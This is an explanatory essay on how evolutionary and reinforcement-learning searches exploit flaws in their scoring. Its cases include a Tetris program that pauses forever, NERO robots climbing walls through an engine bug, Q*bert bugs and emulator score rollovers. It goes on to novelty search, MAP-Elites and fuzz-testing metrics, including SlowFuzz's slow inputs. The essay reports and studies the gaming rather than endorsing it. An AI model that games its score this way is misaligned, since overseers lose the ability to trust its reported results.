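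Tom Murphy's 2013 program for playing Nintendo games avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. His half-joking paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*, describes the method. The program analysed a recording of a person playing a game and picked out the values in the console's memory that tended to rise. It then searched for button presses that would raise them further, rewinding the emulator to try alternatives. At Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, since dropping a piece earned a few points wherever it landed. When the pile had almost reached the top, the program paused the game indefinitely. This preserved the values it was meant to raise, which any other action would soon have spoiled by ending the game. The simplest fix, removing the pause button, would prevent only this exploit.

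### Mistakes in the code

In the game NERO, released in 2005, players train teams of robots that evolve while the game is running. Players can place walls around the robots so that they learn to find their way past obstacles. According to Lehman and colleagues, during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's commercial game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

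The wiggle in NERO appeared consistently, but the blinking platforms in Q\*bert appeared in only one of three finished runs of the plain strategy. This is probably because a robot pressed against a wall tries thousands of small movements, and even a partial climb brings it closer to its goal, whereas the Q\*bert bug gives no reward until the network has completed a whole level in the right way. The wiggle was also easier to notice, because NERO's developers could see robots standing on walls, while the most obvious symptom of the Q\*bert bug was a very good score.

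A game-playing network can also exploit its opponent's code. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately placing a piece extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the new piece, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

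The network could select such distant squares because its output units used an exponential function. If an output of $x$ means a coordinate of $e^x$, 2.3 gives a square about 10 places away and 9.2 gives one about 10,000 places away. A program that stores every square of a 10,000 × 10,000 board at one byte each needs 100 megabytes of memory, more than most personal computers had in 1997. Fairly small changes to the network's weights could therefore turn an ordinary move into one that crashed such a program.

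The move won only because the opponents' programmers had assumed that nobody would play there. A program that stored just the occupied squares would have kept running and then had a free move. One could still call this an exploit of the rules, since the board had no edge and the move was legal.

### Faults in the emulator

Toromanoff and colleagues found a fault in the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator used in most Atari research. In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, it deducted a million points whenever the score reached a million. Their Asterix agent was playing almost perfectly, but its recorded scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values between zero and a million. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points therefore gets a recorded score of 50,000 and ranks below one that earns 600,000.

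Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, ran into the same limit with the search method Go-Explore. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached in a game and the best sequence of actions leading to each. It repeatedly picks a situation, restores the emulator to that point, tries about 100 random actions and adds any new situations to the archive. Afterwards it trains a network to reproduce the best sequences under less predictable conditions.

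The limit is visible in the results for the first stage. In eight of the 55 games, including Q\*bert, Go-Explore's average best score lay between 996,000 and 999,999, and it never exceeded a million in any game. Eight unrelated games are unlikely to share a natural maximum. If reaching a million wipes out the score, the highest recorded result comes from a sequence that ends just short of it. In Q\*bert the average was 999,975, against 13,455 for an average human player, which suggests a source of points that can be repeated endlessly, perhaps the blinking platforms again.

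The human record for Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million, and Ecoffet and colleagues patched the emulator so that scores could pass a million. With some knowledge of the game built in, the trained networks then averaged 1,731,645. Only the time limit still constrained their scores, and without it one network frequently scored more than 40 million in the equivalent of 58 hours of play. Another emulator bug affected a version of Go-Explore that plays its way back to earlier situations instead of restoring them, so Ecoffet and colleagues ended each of that version's games at the first death. This also prevents it from sacrificing a life for points, as the Q\*bert network may have done.

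Even a correctly working emulator has a property that a search can exploit: the same actions always produce the same game. An algorithm can memorise a long sequence of button presses and score well without reacting to the screen at all. The usual countermeasure is sticky actions, where the emulator ignores the chosen action with some probability, typically 25%, and repeats the previous one. If a trick needs ten exact actions in a row, each different from the one before, it survives with probability

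$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$$

and a trick that needs twenty survives only 0.3% of the time. A controller that watches the screen can recover from many of these slips. Toromanoff and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sticky actions drastically reduced the scores of an algorithm that relied on memorised sequences, but did not hurt one that had learned to react. Sticky actions do nothing against an exploit that tolerates small errors, such as collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

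Restoring saved states carries a related risk, which Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. A search that can save its progress after every lucky step will eventually find a way between the cars, and will select it over the longer route across a bridge. No controller could reliably cross between the cars, because the traffic is different each time. The version of Go-Explore that returns to earlier states by playing the game would rarely repeat that crossing, so it is much more likely to end up using the bridge.

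### Searching for bugs on purpose

A program that plays millions of games and builds on whatever scores well is also a good tester. Feldt had proposed using evolution to find software bugs after his aircraft controllers broke their simulator. Game developers have a practical reason to do this, because human testers are expensive and tend to play sensibly. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a tester that combines evolution with reinforcement learning. It selects agents both for winning and for reaching new parts of the game, because an agent that only explores may die before reaching the later stages, and one that only tries to win may keep to a single safe route. The system found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

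A tester has to recognise a bug as well as reach it. Crashes are easy to detect, but other faults need an explicit rule. Toromanoff and colleagues discovered by chance that BattleZone could get stuck, so that 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. They recommend stopping any game that goes five minutes without a reward. They also suggest treating a single reward below −1,000 as a probable score rollover, since they knew of no legitimate penalty that large in their 61 games.

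Neither rule would catch the blinking platforms bug, because the points keep coming and are all positive. A limit on the scoring rate might catch it, since a score of 980,000 in 28 minutes averages nearly 600 points a second, on a level the player has already finished. A tester could also check that completing a level leads to the next one. That check is easy to write for anyone who suspects that the transition might fail, but nobody suspected this before the search found the bug.

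## How does a local optimum differ from an exploit?

The evolution strategy that found the blinking platforms in Q\*bert was also tried on Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and shoots fish and enemy craft. Most runs ended with a network that dived to the sea bed and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. This network scored poorly and would have scored more by coming up for air, whereas the Q\*bert network scored far too well for what it did.

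Score and intended outcome can combine in four ways:

| | Intended outcome achieved | Intended outcome missed |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Solved: a very short program that passes every test | Exploit: blinking platforms in Q\*bert |
| Low score | Good behaviour that the measure fails to reward: near-perfect play in Asterix after the score counter rolls over | Local optimum: the submarine that runs out of oxygen |

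A correct solution can look suspicious. Lehman and colleagues report that when Babak Hodjat evolved programs for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one selected input signal, one program seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation and tested the program on every possible case, but it passed them all. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

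The Asterix agent is a clear example of good behaviour going unrewarded, because it played well and only the recorded score was wrong. More often, the search discards behaviour that is only partly good. A two-legged robot that starts to swing its legs rhythmically has found part of walking, but if it falls over straight away, a score based on distance gives it no credit.

The low-scoring failures include every untrained controller, so a low-scoring controller is a local optimum only if no small change improves its score. Whether a score is low also depends on what it is compared with. The submarine's score of around 1,000 is much higher than random play gets, but a standard reinforcement-learning method gets about 4,000.

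Let $x$ be the controller that the search returned and $g$ one that does the job properly, so that its true value $V(g)$ is greater than $V(x)$. The two failures then differ in how the evaluator scores $g$:

$$\text{local optimum: } S(g) > S(x), \qquad \text{exploit: } S(g) < S(x)$$

A search stuck at a local optimum has failed to reach a better controller that the evaluator would correctly score higher, so the search needs fixing. An exploit is a controller that the evaluator wrongly scores above a better one, and improving the search will only find it faster.

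### Why evolution stayed on the sea bed

Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw a similar failure in the racing game Enduro. The network kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, occasionally hitting a rival car and bouncing back. They call both behaviours local optima that are easy to reach because neither is complex. They believe evolution has difficulty leaving these optima because both score much higher than random play.

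To do better in Seaquest, a network has to detect low oxygen, stop shooting, surface and then return to the fish. A mutated copy that does only part of this probably loses shooting time and still suffocates, so it ranks below copies that stay down and shoot.

Averaging the parents can undo even a complete escape from the local optimum. Suppose one of the 798 copies surfaces at the right moment and ranks first. It gets only about 8% of the weight in the next average, and the other 49 parents all stayed on the sea bed. The averaged network will stay there too, unless surfacing takes only a slight change to the network.

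Salimans and colleagues did not run into this local optimum with their own settings, but later users of their method did. Whether a search gets stuck therefore depends on its settings as well as on the game, whereas an exploit scores points no matter which search finds it.

### Telling them apart

The usual test for a local optimum is to restart the search from different random networks or to let it run longer. The table shows the average score of each of the plain evolution strategy's three runs on each game, after at most two hours and after ten. Each column is sorted from highest to lowest, so scores in the same row can come from different runs.

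| Game | After at most 2 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,307; 1,188; 1,171 | 2,850; 1,203; 947 |
| Enduro | 85; 51; 8 | 87; 77; 69 |
| Q\*bert | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |

In Seaquest, one run scored more than twice as high as the others, which proves that the same method can find something better. Restarts are much less informative in Enduro, where the weaker runs caught up with the best one, which hardly improved. The same would happen if 87 were close to the highest possible score, but the Salimans variant reached 115, so runs can also agree because they all got stuck in the same place.

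People who restart a search usually keep the highest-scoring run. That is sensible with local optima, but it makes exploits more likely to be kept. In Q\*bert, this practice would select the run that found the bug.

Restarts and longer runs only show whether a higher score is available. To find out whether the score reflects success at the intended task, someone has to watch the behaviour or measure something that the search did not maximise, such as the number of levels completed in Q\*bert. Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified the behaviours in all three games by watching them.

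A more direct test is to run a controller that does the job, even a crude hand-written one, through the same evaluator. If it scores higher than the evolved controller, the search is stuck in a local optimum. If it scores lower despite doing the job better, the flaw is in the evaluator. The test can't be used when nobody can write such a controller, which is often why people turn to evolution.

Under this test, whether Sims's falling towers are an exploit or a local optimum depends on the length of the trial. A ten-metre tower that topples averages 0.5 m/s over 10 seconds, which beats a walker moving at 0.3 m/s, so the tower is an exploit. Over 50 seconds it averages only 0.1 m/s, which is slower than the walker. If the search still returns the tower, it is stuck at a local optimum, even though the tower's behaviour is the same.

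### Deceptive fitness functions

Some fitness functions are deceptive, meaning that following higher scores reliably leads a search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare them to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get free, they must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley's working definition of deception is broader and covers any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time.

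They tested the idea with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four that acted as a compass towards the goal. Its score was

$$f = b - d$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the trial and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. Only a robot at the goal can get the maximum, so the formula leaves little room for an exploit. But the maze has dead ends that come close to the goal. To get past them, a robot must take a route on which its score first drops.

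Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the score and selects robots for doing something new. It describes each robot's behaviour by the place where the robot finished, and compares that place with those reached by the current population and by an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The novelty of robot $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in behaviour:

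$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there gets a score near zero. The search uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run. The evolutionary algorithm and its settings were the same throughout, and only the rule for selecting parents changed.

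| Selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. It did help in the medium maze, but it needed about 56,000 trials, while novelty search needed about 18,000.

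They also evolved a two-legged walking robot, running each method 50 times. In 15 simulated seconds, robots evolved by novelty search travelled 4.0 m on average, while those selected for distance travelled 2.9 m. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Once robots have fallen in a particular way, novelty search stops rewarding that kind of fall, so eventually the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for longer.

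The maze results support the claim that straight-line distance was a bad guide to this objective, which is narrower than Lehman and Stanley's conclusion that the problem can lie in pursuing the objective itself. Distance along the corridors would have fallen with every step in the right direction, although computing it requires a map. Novelty search also requires some knowledge, because someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its fitness instead of its position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

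Novelty search also usually failed when two of the maze's outer walls were removed. Robots could then score as novel by wandering to new spots outside the maze. Novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search gives no credit for doing something well. Quality-diversity search looks for many kinds of behaviour and keeps the best example of each. Its simplest form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

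1. Choose a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that should vary, such as its height and weight. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms one cell of a map.
2. Generate some random candidates, test them and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant, or combine it with another occupant.
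4. Test the new candidate and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it outscores the occupant, which it then replaces.
5. Repeat the last two steps until time runs out.

A candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell, so a slow, heavy robot can survive even if light robots are ten times faster. This helps with deception because the slow robot's descendants may outperform every light robot. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four good solutions, the lines of descent often ran through many distant parts of the map.

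Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on a small pattern-recognition task, with 20 runs each and equal numbers of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more of the map and also found better single solutions, even though the ordinary algorithm was designed only to find the best one. Mouret and Clune attributed this to the task being deceptive. They published the paper as an early draft and warned that they would redo all the experiments, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

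### Adding novelty to an evolution strategy

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried these ideas on much larger networks. They took the Salimans variant of the evolution strategy and replaced the score in its update with a mixture of score and novelty:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ w F_i + (1-w) N_i \right] \epsilon_i$$

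Here $F_i$ is copy $i$'s score and $N_i$ is its novelty. With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary strategy, and with $w = 0$ it is pure novelty search. They also tried an equal mixture, for which they first converted scores and novelties to ranks. In an adaptive version they tried, $w$ starts at 1, falls while the best score stagnates and rises again after an improvement.

In two of the tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk, first on an open floor and then with a three-sided enclosure in front of it. The second task rewarded distance travelled straight ahead, a path that led into the enclosure. The table gives medians over ten runs for the humanoid and five for each Atari game. The two humanoid tasks used different rewards, so their scores are not comparable.

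| Task | Score only | Novelty only | Equal mixture | Adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open floor | 8,099 | 6,011 | 6,757 | 7,923 |
| Humanoid, enclosure | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Gravitar | 1,129 | 528 | 733 | 1,141 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When trained on score alone, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run, and the Seaquest agent again ended on the sea bed. Pure novelty search learned to come up for air in all five runs but shot poorly. The equal mixture learned to do both. The adaptive mixture failed in Seaquest because it changed $w$ by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so $w$ could not have fallen below 0.8 in 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues let it change every 10 generations, it did as well as the equal mixture.

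They tested 12 Atari games and had seen the ordinary strategy get stuck in five. The equal mixture scored higher in all five, though only by 877 to 872 in Beam Rider. Of the other seven games, it scored lower in six and tied at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding novelty lowers scores when the search isn't stuck, and the adaptive mixture avoided most of that loss.

Two details make the cause of these gains less clear. The novelty versions trained three to five networks and gave more training to the more novel ones, while the ordinary strategy trained only one. The experiment did not separate the effect of this setup from the effect of the novelty term. In the Atari games, novelty was the difference in the console's memory, added up over every moment of play, so a longer game tended to count as more novel, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge. In Seaquest, coming up for air makes the game longer,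 so the novelty term probably worked partly as a hidden reward for survival.

*Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to transformers, a newer type of network used in most language models.

### Does diversity reduce gaming?

Diversity should help when the intended behaviour scores higher than the exploit but is harder to reach. For example, in a 50-second trial, a search that keeps slow crawlers as well as toppling towers has a better chance of finding a walker. MAP-Elites also helps when the exploit scores highest. The exploit's descendants can take over the whole population in an ordinary search, but in MAP-Elites they can fill only the cells that match their features. Solutions that behave as intended survive in other cells, and the designer can choose one of them.

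On the other hand, a search for variety is likely to find more exploits in total. It visits more unusual conditions, where simulators are least reliable, and bugs often produce results that count as new. If a physics error throws a robot through a wall, the search may reward it for reaching a place no other robot has reached. In MAP-Elites, an exploit has to beat only the solution already in its cell, and if the cell is empty it has nothing to beat. A map with 1,000 filled cells contains 1,000 solutions, each selected for a high score, and someone has to check any that they intend to use.

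The novelty measure is also a proxy. The robots that wandered outside the maze scored well on novelty without learning to find their way through it, much as a tower that topples over scores well on speed without walking.

The experiments above measured scores, success rates and variety but did not count exploits, so they don't settle the matter. A direct test would be to plant known bugs in a simulator, give an ordinary search and MAP-Elites the same number of trials, and count how many of the controllers each returns depend on a bug. On current evidence, quality-diversity search looks more useful for exposing an evaluator's flaws than for avoiding them.

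MAP-Elites produced two well-known surprises that show how hard such a count would be. One is the six-legged robot's elbow gait, which filled the cell for gaits in which none of the six feet touch the ground. It qualified partly because the evaluator ignored the first few tenths of a second, including any foot contact while the robot flipped over. The researchers deliberately excluded this period so that they could judge the steady gait and not the starting position, although the exclusion looks like a loophole.

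The elbow gait is not gaming, because the researchers wanted spare gaits for a damaged robot. Such a robot tests gaits in the real world before it settles on one, so a gait that worked only in the simulator would waste a trial and do little other harm.

The other surprise involved a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions. Lehman and colleagues list this result, but not the elbow gait, under "unintended debugging".

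The forced grip is a solution for someone who only wants the box moved, provided that a real gripper would give way without breaking. But the researchers had disabled the gripper to find out what the arm could do without grasping, so for their purpose it is an exploit. The fingers could evidently still move under force, and the researchers would have had to lock them in place to answer their question.

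## What does a fuzzer maximise, and when does that mislead it?

Software testers also use searches that reward new behaviour, but their purpose is to find flaws. A fuzzer generates many inputs to make a program misbehave, usually by crashing. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is one of the best known. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, cite a comparison in which AFL found 68 bugs in 24 hours, while a tool that analyses a program's logic found 16. Feldt's proposal to find software bugs by evolution was an early form of the same idea.

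### The fuzzing loop

Suppose the program under test reads image files. In outline, AFL works like this:

1. Start a queue with a few sample files, called seeds.
2. Pick a file from the queue and alter it at random, for example by flipping bits or overwriting bytes.
3. Run the program on the altered file. Extra instructions in the program record which jumps between blocks of code it makes. These jumps are called edges.
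4. If the file reached an edge that no earlier file had reached, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it. If the program crashed, save the file for the developers.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

This loop of mutation, trial and selection is an evolutionary algorithm, and Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues (2017), in *SlowFuzz*, describe AFL as an evolutionary fuzzer. The score of an input $x$ is its new coverage,

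$$f(x) = \left|E(x) \setminus E_{\text{seen}}\right|$$

where $E(x)$ is the set of edges that $x$ executes and $E_{\text{seen}}$ the set that earlier inputs have executed. AFL keeps every input with a score above zero. (It also notes roughly how often each edge runs, which this formula leaves out.)

The same file would score zero if AFL tried it again, so the search resembles novelty search more than a search for the fastest walking robot. Crashes don't count towards the score, and a file gets no credit for being one byte away from causing one. AFL finds crashes only because it tries so many files in so many parts of the code.

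### Flaws in the program and flaws in the test

A fuzzer is meant to break the program under test, whereas a search that breaks a simulator has usually exploited a flaw in its evaluator. But the program is only one part of the fuzzer's evaluator, and a flaw in another part can produce results that look impressive but are useless to the developers.

The harness is a small program that passes the generated bytes to the code under test. Maintainers or outside security researchers usually write the harnesses for the open-source projects studied in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022). Suppose a library function takes some data and its length, and the harness passes 80 bytes of data but gives the length as 100. The function reads past the end of the data and crashes. No correct program would call the function that way, so the bug is in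 the harness. To rule this out, a developer has to check whether a legitimate caller could cause the same crash.

Crashes can also depend on other parts of the test. In *UNIFUZZ*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) re-ran 329,857 crashing inputs with two standard tools, a memory-error detector and a debugger. Both tools confirmed 61% of the crashes, only one confirmed another 27%, and neither confirmed the remaining 12%. An unconfirmed crash may still be real, since the debugger revealed arithmetic errors in the video program ffmpeg that the memory-error detector missed. But some inputs crashed a program only in the version compiled for AFL. The percentages do not show how common faults in the harness are, because they do not count them separately.

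Counting crashes is also hard because one bug can crash a program in thousands of slightly different ways. AFL tries to filter out duplicates by treating a crash as unique only if the run used an edge that no earlier crash had used, or skipped an edge that all earlier crashes had used. If a program can reach a single faulty function by two routes, this rule counts two unique crashes.

Klees and colleagues measured the error for cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. They fuzzed an old version and collected 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs. Then they built all 812 later versions whose source code had changed, ran every input on every version, and noted which change stopped each crash. Nine bug fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs, an average of more than 6,000 per bug. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes, and another caused only two.

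AFL does not select inputs for crashing, so it was not gaming its own score. But researchers do select fuzzers by their crash counts. In the same experiment, a modified version called AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a statistically significant difference, but only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not significant. Comparing the two by crash count would have exaggerated AFLFast's advantage, because most of the extra crashes were duplicates.

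Luck makes such comparisons even less reliable. On another program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, AFL's median was 400 and AFLFast's was about 1,250. Nearly three fifths of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed seemed to compare single runs.

### When the score is flat

Many file formats begin with a fixed value that a program checks before reading further. If the value is 32 bits long, four random bytes match it with probability $1/2^{32}$, so a fuzzer needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

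The number is so large because every wrong value sends the program down the same branch. An input with three correct bytes therefore scores no higher than one with none. With no differences in score to select on, the evolutionary algorithm becomes a random search.

Now suppose the program checks the four bytes one after another, with a separate branch for each. The first correct byte reaches a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, and all four take

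$$4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$$

tries, or about one second. This assumes that the fuzzer changes only the byte that matters next. If it has to hit on the right byte in a 1,000-byte file as well, it needs about a million tries, or 17 minutes. Both versions of the program accept exactly the same files, and only the amount of feedback differs.

A more general remedy is branch distance, which comes from search-based testing, the use of optimisation to find situations in which a system fails. It measures how close a condition came to being true:

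| Condition that should hold | Distance while it does not |
|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a \le b$ | $a - b$ |
| $P$ and $Q$ | distance of $P$ plus distance of $Q$ |
| $P$ or $Q$ | the smaller of the two distances |

The search minimises a distance that is zero when the condition holds. If a program requires the value 1,000, an input of 900 has a distance of 100 and ranks above an input of 500. If the search doubles its step each time the distance falls, and starts again with a small step when it overshoots, it finds any 32-bit value in fewer than 1,000 tries.

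Often the target lies behind several nested conditions. The usual score is then

$$f = m + \frac{d}{d+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of further conditions that the program never got to and $d$ is the distance at the condition where it turned away. The fraction is always below 1, so getting past one more condition counts for more than any improvement at the current one.

Branch distance cannot help when the program has already discarded the information. If one part of a program sets a flag to true or false and another part tests the flag, the distance is either 0 or 1 and the score is flat again. With a checksum, the distance may be misleading. A good checksum changes completely when one byte of the file changes, so a checksum numerically close to the right one is not evidence that the file is close to a valid one.

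Klees and colleagues describe several ways fuzzers deal with conditions that are hard to satisfy. Steelix and Angora add finer feedback about progress towards satisfying a condition. Driller occasionally uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen branch. T-Fuzz removes the checks from the program, which makes the code behind them easy to reach. However, a crash in the modified program may be impossible in the original, where the check would have rejected the input.

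Li and colleagues compared eight fuzzers on 20 real programs. QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, found significantly more bugs than AFL on 13 of the programs, while T-Fuzz did so on none.

Language models provide another way past difficult checks, because a model trained on code can write an input that already has the required structure. ATLANTIS, which combines language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution, won the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) uses a language model to test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Randomly altered bytes almost never form a valid program, but nearly half of the model's C programs compiled.

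These searches can also stall because the model starts repeating the same style of program. Five separate copies of Fuzz4All, an earlier fuzzer of this kind, together covered about 258,000 lines of the GCC compiler's own code in 24 hours, fewer than the roughly 293,000 that a single copy had covered. FunFuzz reached about 330,000. It gives each of five populations a different starting instruction and selects programs for the new compiler code they reach. Every three hours, it copies some high-scoring programs from the stronger populations to the weaker ones.

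### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

The basic argument for coverage is that a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. It is correct, but it makes coverage a necessary condition for finding a bug, not a sufficient one. Take a program that computes an average with

`average = total / count`

Suppose every input reaches a certain line of code, but the program crashes only when the input's count is 0. An input with a count of 5 covers the line completely, so coverage then gives the fuzzer no reason to try other counts.

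Early measurements of how much this matters in practice were discouraging. Li and colleagues ran each of eight fuzzers 30 times on each program and compared the number of bugs found with the number of lines covered. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most of the values were below 0.60. On the network tool tcpdump, MOPT covered the most code but QSYM found the most bugs. QSYM found 204 bugs that none of the other fuzzers found, and MOPT found four.

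Böhme and colleagues ran a larger study, testing ten fuzzers on 24 programs with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. They also counted bugs more carefully. Software reduced 341,595 bug reports to 409, and two engineers examined those by hand and identified 235 distinct bugs.

As a fuzzer covered more code, it also found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage gave a noticeably different order from ranking them by bugs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after a day. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage was worse at finding bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs.

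An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | After one hour | After one day |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer A | 10,000 branches, 2 bugs | 20,000 branches, 6 bugs |
| Fuzzer B | 9,000 branches, 3 bugs | 19,000 branches, 7 bugs |

Across the four cells, the correlation between branches covered and bugs found is 0.94. Yet fuzzer A always covers more code, and fuzzer B always finds more bugs. Coverage is therefore a good guide to whether a fuzzer is making progress, but choosing between these two by coverage would mean picking the one that finds fewer bugs.

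A later study suggests that coverage is only part of the problem. In *In Bugs We Trust*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently bug counts rank fuzzers. They split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings, repeating this for many different splits. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly between halves, but rankings by bugs agreed only weakly on the data from Böhme and colleagues, and moderately on Magma, a set of programs designed for counting bugs.

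On the first set, coverage on one half even predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, the two did about equally well. Bug counts probably did no better than coverage because bugs are rare. Böhme and colleagues had 235 bugs across all the programs, and in seven programs no fuzzer found any, whereas a single program can have hundreds of thousands of branches. A few lucky finds can therefore reorder a ranking by bugs but hardly affect one by coverage.

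Coverage is a reasonable way to compare existing fuzzers, especially on programs where none of them finds a bug. But it may not stay reliable if developers tune new fuzzers to maximise it, since the tuning could favour code that is easy to reach and contains few bugs. *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of benchmark design, found that several properties of the test programs also significantly influence how fuzzers rank by coverage.

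The size of a coverage gain is also a poor predictor of how many more bugs a fuzzer will find. The table compares FunFuzz with Fuzz4All after 24 hours and gives the number of distinct internal compiler failures over three runs.

| Compiler | Extra lines covered by FunFuzz | Failures found by FunFuzz | Failures found by Fuzz4All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (for C) | 13% | 14 | 5 |
| Clang (for C) | 6% | 24 | 14 |
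| G++ (for C++) | 31% | 24 | 12 |
| Clang++ (for C++) | 4% | 64 | 15 |

FunFuzz beat the other fuzzer on both coverage and failures found every time, but its smallest gain in coverage came with its largest gain in failures. A third fuzzer, Kitten, covered 2% less of Clang than FunFuzz and found 26 failures, compared with FunFuzz's 24. That difference in failures is too small to mean much, although it does show that slightly higher coverage doesn't guarantee finding more failures.

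### Different scores find different faults

Some faults hardly show up in coverage. An attacker can sometimes paralyse a server with a small input that takes extremely long to process, although the program never crashes. Fuzzers that search for new edges tend to miss such inputs, because running a loop a million times reaches no more code than running it once.

Sorting is a simple example. The quicksort method picks one element, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. If it always picks the first element and the list is already sorted, one group is always empty. Sorting $n$ elements then takes

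$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which is 2,016 for 64 elements. A randomly ordered list of that length takes about 360. Both lists run the same lines of code.

Petsios and colleagues changed a standard coverage-guided fuzzer to select inputs for the number of instructions the program executes. They called the result SlowFuzz and ran it on the quicksort code from the OpenBSD operating system, with inputs of 64 bytes and a million generations. It found inputs that took 3.3 times as many instructions as the fastest input. With coverage as the score, the slowdown was only 23%. (Elsewhere the paper puts coverage guidance below 5% on all the real quicksort programs it tested, which would make the contrast larger.)

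The gap was much wider for bzip2, a file compression program. SlowFuzz built compressed files of at most 250 bytes that took around 0.2 seconds each to unpack, about 300 times as long as ordinary ones. Coverage guidance again reached no more than about 24%.

SlowFuzz also generated search patterns that are slow to match. One of them, `(b+)+c`, matches one or more groups of the letter b followed by a c. A run of $n$ b's can be divided into groups in $2^{n-1}$ ways, and if no c follows, a simple matching program may try them all before it fails. For 30 letters, that is more than 500 million ways. Over 100 sessions, SlowFuzz was given no information about how such patterns work, yet it produced 6,201 valid patterns that slowed matching. For 78 of them, the matching time grew exponentially.

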